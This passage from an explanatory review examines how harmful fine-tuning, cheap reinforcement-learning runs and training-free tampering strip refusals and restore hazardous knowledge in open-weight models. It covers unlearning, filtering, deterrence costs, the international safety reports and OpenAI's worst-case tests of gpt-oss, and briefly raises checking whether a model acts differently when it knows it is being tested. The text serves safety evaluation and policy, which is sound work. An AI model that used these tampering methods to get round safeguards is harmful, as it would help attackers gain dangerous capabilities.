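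The dollar cost of an attack doesn't include the damage it can do to the model's abilities. An attack therefore counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this rule, the search could choose attacks that cost almost nothing in computing but left the model obedient and useless to an attacker who wants expert help. In one case, Qwen3-8B became very compliant, but its MMLU-Pro score dropped from 59% to 18%.

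With the rule in place, the strongest attack still raised every model's score above 0.74. Models with seven or eight billion weights and no added defence reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the 21 models had added defences. One of these, the refusal version of TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but it scored only about 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original.

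In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues showed how much a defence's apparent strength can depend on the attack used to test it. They limited the attacker to 64 steps and to data in which only 2% of examples were harmful, then tuned two defences against that attack. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, which a developer could truthfully report as an 88% reduction. But under the full-strength attack, every defended model they tried scored at least 0.82, so resistance to the weaker attack is of little use if an attacker can easily run the stronger one.

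The larger model did not seem to resist fine-tuning better. In preliminary tests with 30 trials, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 under one kind of fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the version with eight billion, though the attack cost more on the larger model.

Attackers can tamper with a model using methods that involve no training and take fewer resources than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning remain brittle under these methods.

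### Whether a higher cost deters anyone

A safeguard can still be useful if it is cheap to remove. Many people who might misuse a model have no plan, little patience and no idea how to fine-tune one, and some of them will give up if the model can't answer. A delay may also help if it gives software companies time to fix weaknesses or laboratories time to tighten their checks on orders.

Having to tamper with the model at all is probably what deters attackers. For someone who can already run 100 fine-tuning steps, increasing that to 10,000 adds hours of waiting and a little under $40 in computing costs, but requires no new skill. That is unlikely to deter many of them. Needing rare data or expert judgement should deter more.

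The attacker's alternatives matter as much as the price, because nobody needs to spend $39 on a safeguarded model if an equally good one without the safeguard is free. On the standard WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained for comparison scores 52.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which anyone can download, scores 72.4%. Their filtered models are research models and were not meant to compete with Llama, but a safeguard deters attackers only to the extent that the model offers something they can't get elsewhere. It would matter most on an open-weight model that was clearly ahead of the others.

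Sharing is a more serious problem for the deterrence argument, because an attacker who restores a model can publish it for everyone else to download. Split among 1,000 users, the $39 attack costs about four cents each, and even the $70,000 needed to train a model from scratch comes to $70 each. According to The Irish Times, one developer says people have used his software to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. Those models had their refusals removed, so the figures show how readily people share altered models, but not whether anyone shares models with restored hazardous knowledge.

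A safeguard can deter nearly everyone and still fail in this way. Suppose that 10,000 people want to misuse a model and the cost puts off 99% of them (all the figures here are invented). That leaves 100 people. If each has a probability q of publishing a restored copy, the chance that none of the n people does so is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 5% and n at 100, the chance that no copy appears is 0.6%. To raise it to 50%, the safeguard would have to leave only about 13 people willing and able to carry out the attack, which means deterring more than 99.8%.

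q may be much lower for hazardous knowledge than for refusals. Many people want models that don't refuse, whether for fiction or because being turned down annoys them. Few people want a model with better virology, and someone planning an attack has good reason to keep a restored model secret. Hosting companies might also remove such a model faster, although they can't recall copies already downloaded. With q at 0.1%, the chance that none of the 100 people publishes rises to about 90%, and the safeguard then protects against most of the 9,900 people it put off, but not against the 100 who restored the model for themselves.

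## How safety reports and OpenAI's open-weight release treat these safeguards

Several groups of experts have assessed these safeguards together, which a developer needs before publishing a model's weights. The earliest group already doubted that unlearning was robust, and later surveys give it a smaller role than its developers did. In August 2025, OpenAI took a different approach with its open-weight model gpt-oss. It estimated what an attacker could do with the model after breaking the safeguards, and used that estimate to help decide whether to release it.

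### The international reports

In May 2024, two months after Li and colleagues published RMU, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) summarised the state of unlearning for governments. It was the interim edition of a review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and 75 experts contributed to it. The report says that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", but warns that the methods often fail to work robustly and may damage knowledge the developer wanted to keep. The first version of TAR appeared three months after the report, and a month later Łucki and colleagues undid RMU with ten unrelated examples.

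Two other points in the interim edition anticipated later findings. The first is that the amount of human feedback used in fine-tuning is tiny compared with the trillions of data points used in pretraining, so it may not fully remove harmful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues later gave a similar reason for filtering the training data instead. The second is that methods for assessing a model's internal representations are imprecise, which is a reason for caution about the linear probes behind RMU's robustness claim.

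The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, warned that safety updates can't reach every copy of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published that February, gives open-weight models their own section under risk management. The next section covers societal resilience, meaning measures that limit the harm when prevention fails. For biological attacks, its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling vaccines. The report concludes that current risk management techniques are "improving but insufficient". But it also found little evidence on how well resilience measures work against harms from AI, so they are not a better-tested alternative for governments. Its advice to avoid depending on any single safeguard is not a retreat, because the interim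 edition had already recommended several overlapping layers of defence.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release, and lists reliable unlearning among the things researchers still have to develop. For biological and chemical weapons, it calls for tests to confirm that nobody can "easily" retrain the knowledge into a model, but it doesn't specify how much effort counts as easy.

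These documents agree partly because some of the same people worked on them. Stephen Casper was in the writing group for the 2024 and 2026 editions and was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus. He also co-wrote the two research surveys that follow. Many other experts contributed to the international documents, but the documents' conclusions are not fully independent of one another.

### A smaller job for unlearning

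In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) keep a strict definition of unlearning, under which the changed system should neither show nor retain the unwanted knowledge. But they narrow what they expect unlearning to achieve. They consider it promising for data removal, such as deleting one person's details, but fundamentally limited for capability control, which means preventing a model from doing something regardless of where it learned how.

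Their reasoning starts with the difficulty of specifying what the developer should remove. A single training record is easy to identify, but general knowledge is harder because it is spread across many documents. Some knowledge is dangerous only if misused, such as the details of a software flaw, which a defender needs to fix it. The hardest case is an ability that comes from combining harmless pieces of knowledge. A model might work out an attack on a computer system from ordinary programming knowledge, even if the developer had removed every description of that attack.

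They also argue that unlearning can undermine other safeguards. A model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to recognise them in new situations, so keeping it safe may require some of the knowledge the developer wants to remove.

Barez and colleagues support these points with argument and earlier research, and report no experiments of their own. Later results on filtering give some reason to doubt that models easily reconstruct missing knowledge. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored close to chance on hazardous biology, although their training data included plenty of other biology. But these models were fairly small, and the tests mostly measured factual recall. A model that reasons better might well combine its remaining knowledge into something more dangerous.

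Their optimism about data removal also calls for some caution. Hu and colleagues got an unlearned model to reproduce passages from a Harry Potter novel word for word, which is the kind of text a copyright holder would want removed. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that privacy law treats data as either deleted or not, while current checks can only show that deletion is probable.

Barez and colleagues also suggest a use for unlearning that depends less on resisting attackers. A developer could unlearn what a model knows about its own training and testing, then check whether it behaves differently. Because the developer keeps the weights, nobody else can restore the knowledge. For hazardous capabilities, however, they want researchers to develop alternatives to unlearning, which they describe as "one component in a broader safety framework".

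### Dozens of steps and sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues judge these safeguards more harshly for open-weight models. They write that attackers have consistently undone the best fine-tuning and unlearning methods "within dozens of steps" of adversarial fine-tuning. They put the best defences at several hundred steps, counting only resistance that outside testers have confirmed. This excludes the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported from their own tests of filtering.

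Casper and colleagues compare those several hundred steps with developers' own results, which are counted in examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples, so some of the gap may come from the difference in units. Their more important doubt is whether anyone can build enough resistance into a model to create a meaningful barrier, because even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

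They list 16 open problems in five areas:

| Area | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which kinds of harm filtering prevents; how to filter across languages, media and larger models; when dangerous abilities arise from harmless data |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | How to make unlearning more tamper resistant; how to give a model false beliefs about hazardous procedures without side effects; how to keep a model from using harmful material it looks up |
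| Tampering tests | How to build rigorous benchmarks; which modifications belong in a worst-case estimate; how to identify the most effective attacks and defences; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | Whether users could reconstruct the withheld part of a model that runs partly on the developer's machines; how to make such splits cheaper; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
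| Tracing models | How to make watermarks survive modification; how to infer which model another one came from; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

For unlearning, they suggest running the methods for longer or during pretraining, which resembles what Glarou and Jaggi did in *DETER*. They also suggest training against a wider range of attacks and studying models that never learned the subject. But they acknowledge that methods applied after training may have a fundamental limit.

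They also took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a model in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most downloaded model from that year. Six of the ten mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the model. The survey shows that the makers of the most popular open-weight models were not asking the public to rely on these methods, though some may use safeguards they didn't write about.

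### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of open-weight models usually report how often the released version refuses harmful requests, which reveals little about what the model will do after someone trains the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore modified a near-final version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

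OpenAI assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train an equally good model from scratch. Even $1 million is more than 25,000 times the $39 estimated earlier for the attack on a filtered model.

OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. One round of this training cut the refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly 0% without reducing the model's other abilities. OpenAI then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions.

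OpenAI compared the results with two kinds of model. The first was o3, a closed model it had judged to be below the "High" risk level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. If the modified gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should be below the threshold too. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that does not refuse, since refusals would have made it look weaker than it was. The second was open-weight models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Comparing gpt-oss with these showed whether it would give an attacker anything new.

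### What the attack achieved

| Tests | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | About level on two, slightly better on one, clearly better on one |
| Four biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
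| Cybersecurity tests | No better on any | Not compared |

On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, so a developer who measured only refusals would have reported a perfect result. The modified model exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available without substantially advancing it, and they say this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They summarise the modified model as weaker than o3. It was weaker on OpenAI's own biology tests, but SecureBio found hardly any difference between the two models in its tests.

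In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model failed mostly because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily, and it had already been trained extensively in planning and tool use. In simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints.

An attacker can also let a model try again until it succeeds. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with a variant of the formula for repeated fine-tuning runs:

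chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and an α below 1 means extra attempts help less because they tend to fail in the same way. The model would need an estimated 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

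The study also reports that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective. However, halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing it, and the two models differ in other ways that make them hard to compare.

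### What a worst-case test can establish

Unlike claims about how much effort it takes to break a safeguard, OpenAI's test measures what an attacker could do with the model afterwards. If the modified model offers little that people can't already get, the decision to release the original can hold even if the safeguard fails completely. The developer then doesn't need to know how many attackers there are, what they would spend or whether one of them would share the result.

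OpenAI's argument resembles an engineering safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product's risk stays within an acceptable level. Bengio noted in the interim edition that such a case is easier to make for less capable systems. OpenAI's argument works because gpt-oss has limited capabilities, whereas the claims for RMU and TAR were about making hazardous knowledge inaccessible in models that already had it.

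The developer wants to know the most an attacker could get out of the model, but the test shows only what one team got. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple. They also did not try the obvious attack on OpenAI's data filtering, which is to pretrain the model further on the hazardous documents that were removed. Still, a team with the developer's own training methods probably came much closer to the maximum than most outside testers could.

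Later attackers will have better tools to use on the same weights. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b is downloaded over three million times a month, so an estimate that turns out too low will affect many copies.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. This error is on the cautious side, because it makes gpt-oss look relatively riskier. The threshold is harder to check, because OpenAI both defined it and judged that o3 fell below it. Most of the tests are also harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, and none measured whether a novice with the model would succeed.

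### When the modified model is too dangerous

Comparing each release with existing models can let the risk grow unnoticed. Suppose, as an invented example, that every new open-weight model scores two points higher on a biology test than the best one before it. Each developer could truthfully call the difference small, yet after ten releases the score would be 20 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and ask developers to also consider the absolute level of risk.

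If a worst-case test shows that the modified model itself crosses the threshold, the developer can only decide not to publish the weights. The developer of a closed model can instead release it with more safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so in 2025, after tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Filters around the model don't protect open weights, so the developer would need a safeguard within the weights that withstands an attacker with millions of dollars. No published method has come close to demonstrating this.

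Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may reach the High level if progress continues. They write that safe releases will then probably need new approaches, including methods that keep users from tuning a model for certain tasks. Their examples include work by Henderson and colleagues and by Tamirisa and colleagues, so they return to tamper resistance for the releases where its failure would matter most.

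That point may already have arrived. OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. If the same lag holds for biology, a comparable open-weight model would have appeared by July 2026. This inference is rough because the lag varies between capabilities. The consensus calls for developers to test models against deliberate retraining before release, but Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported doing so.
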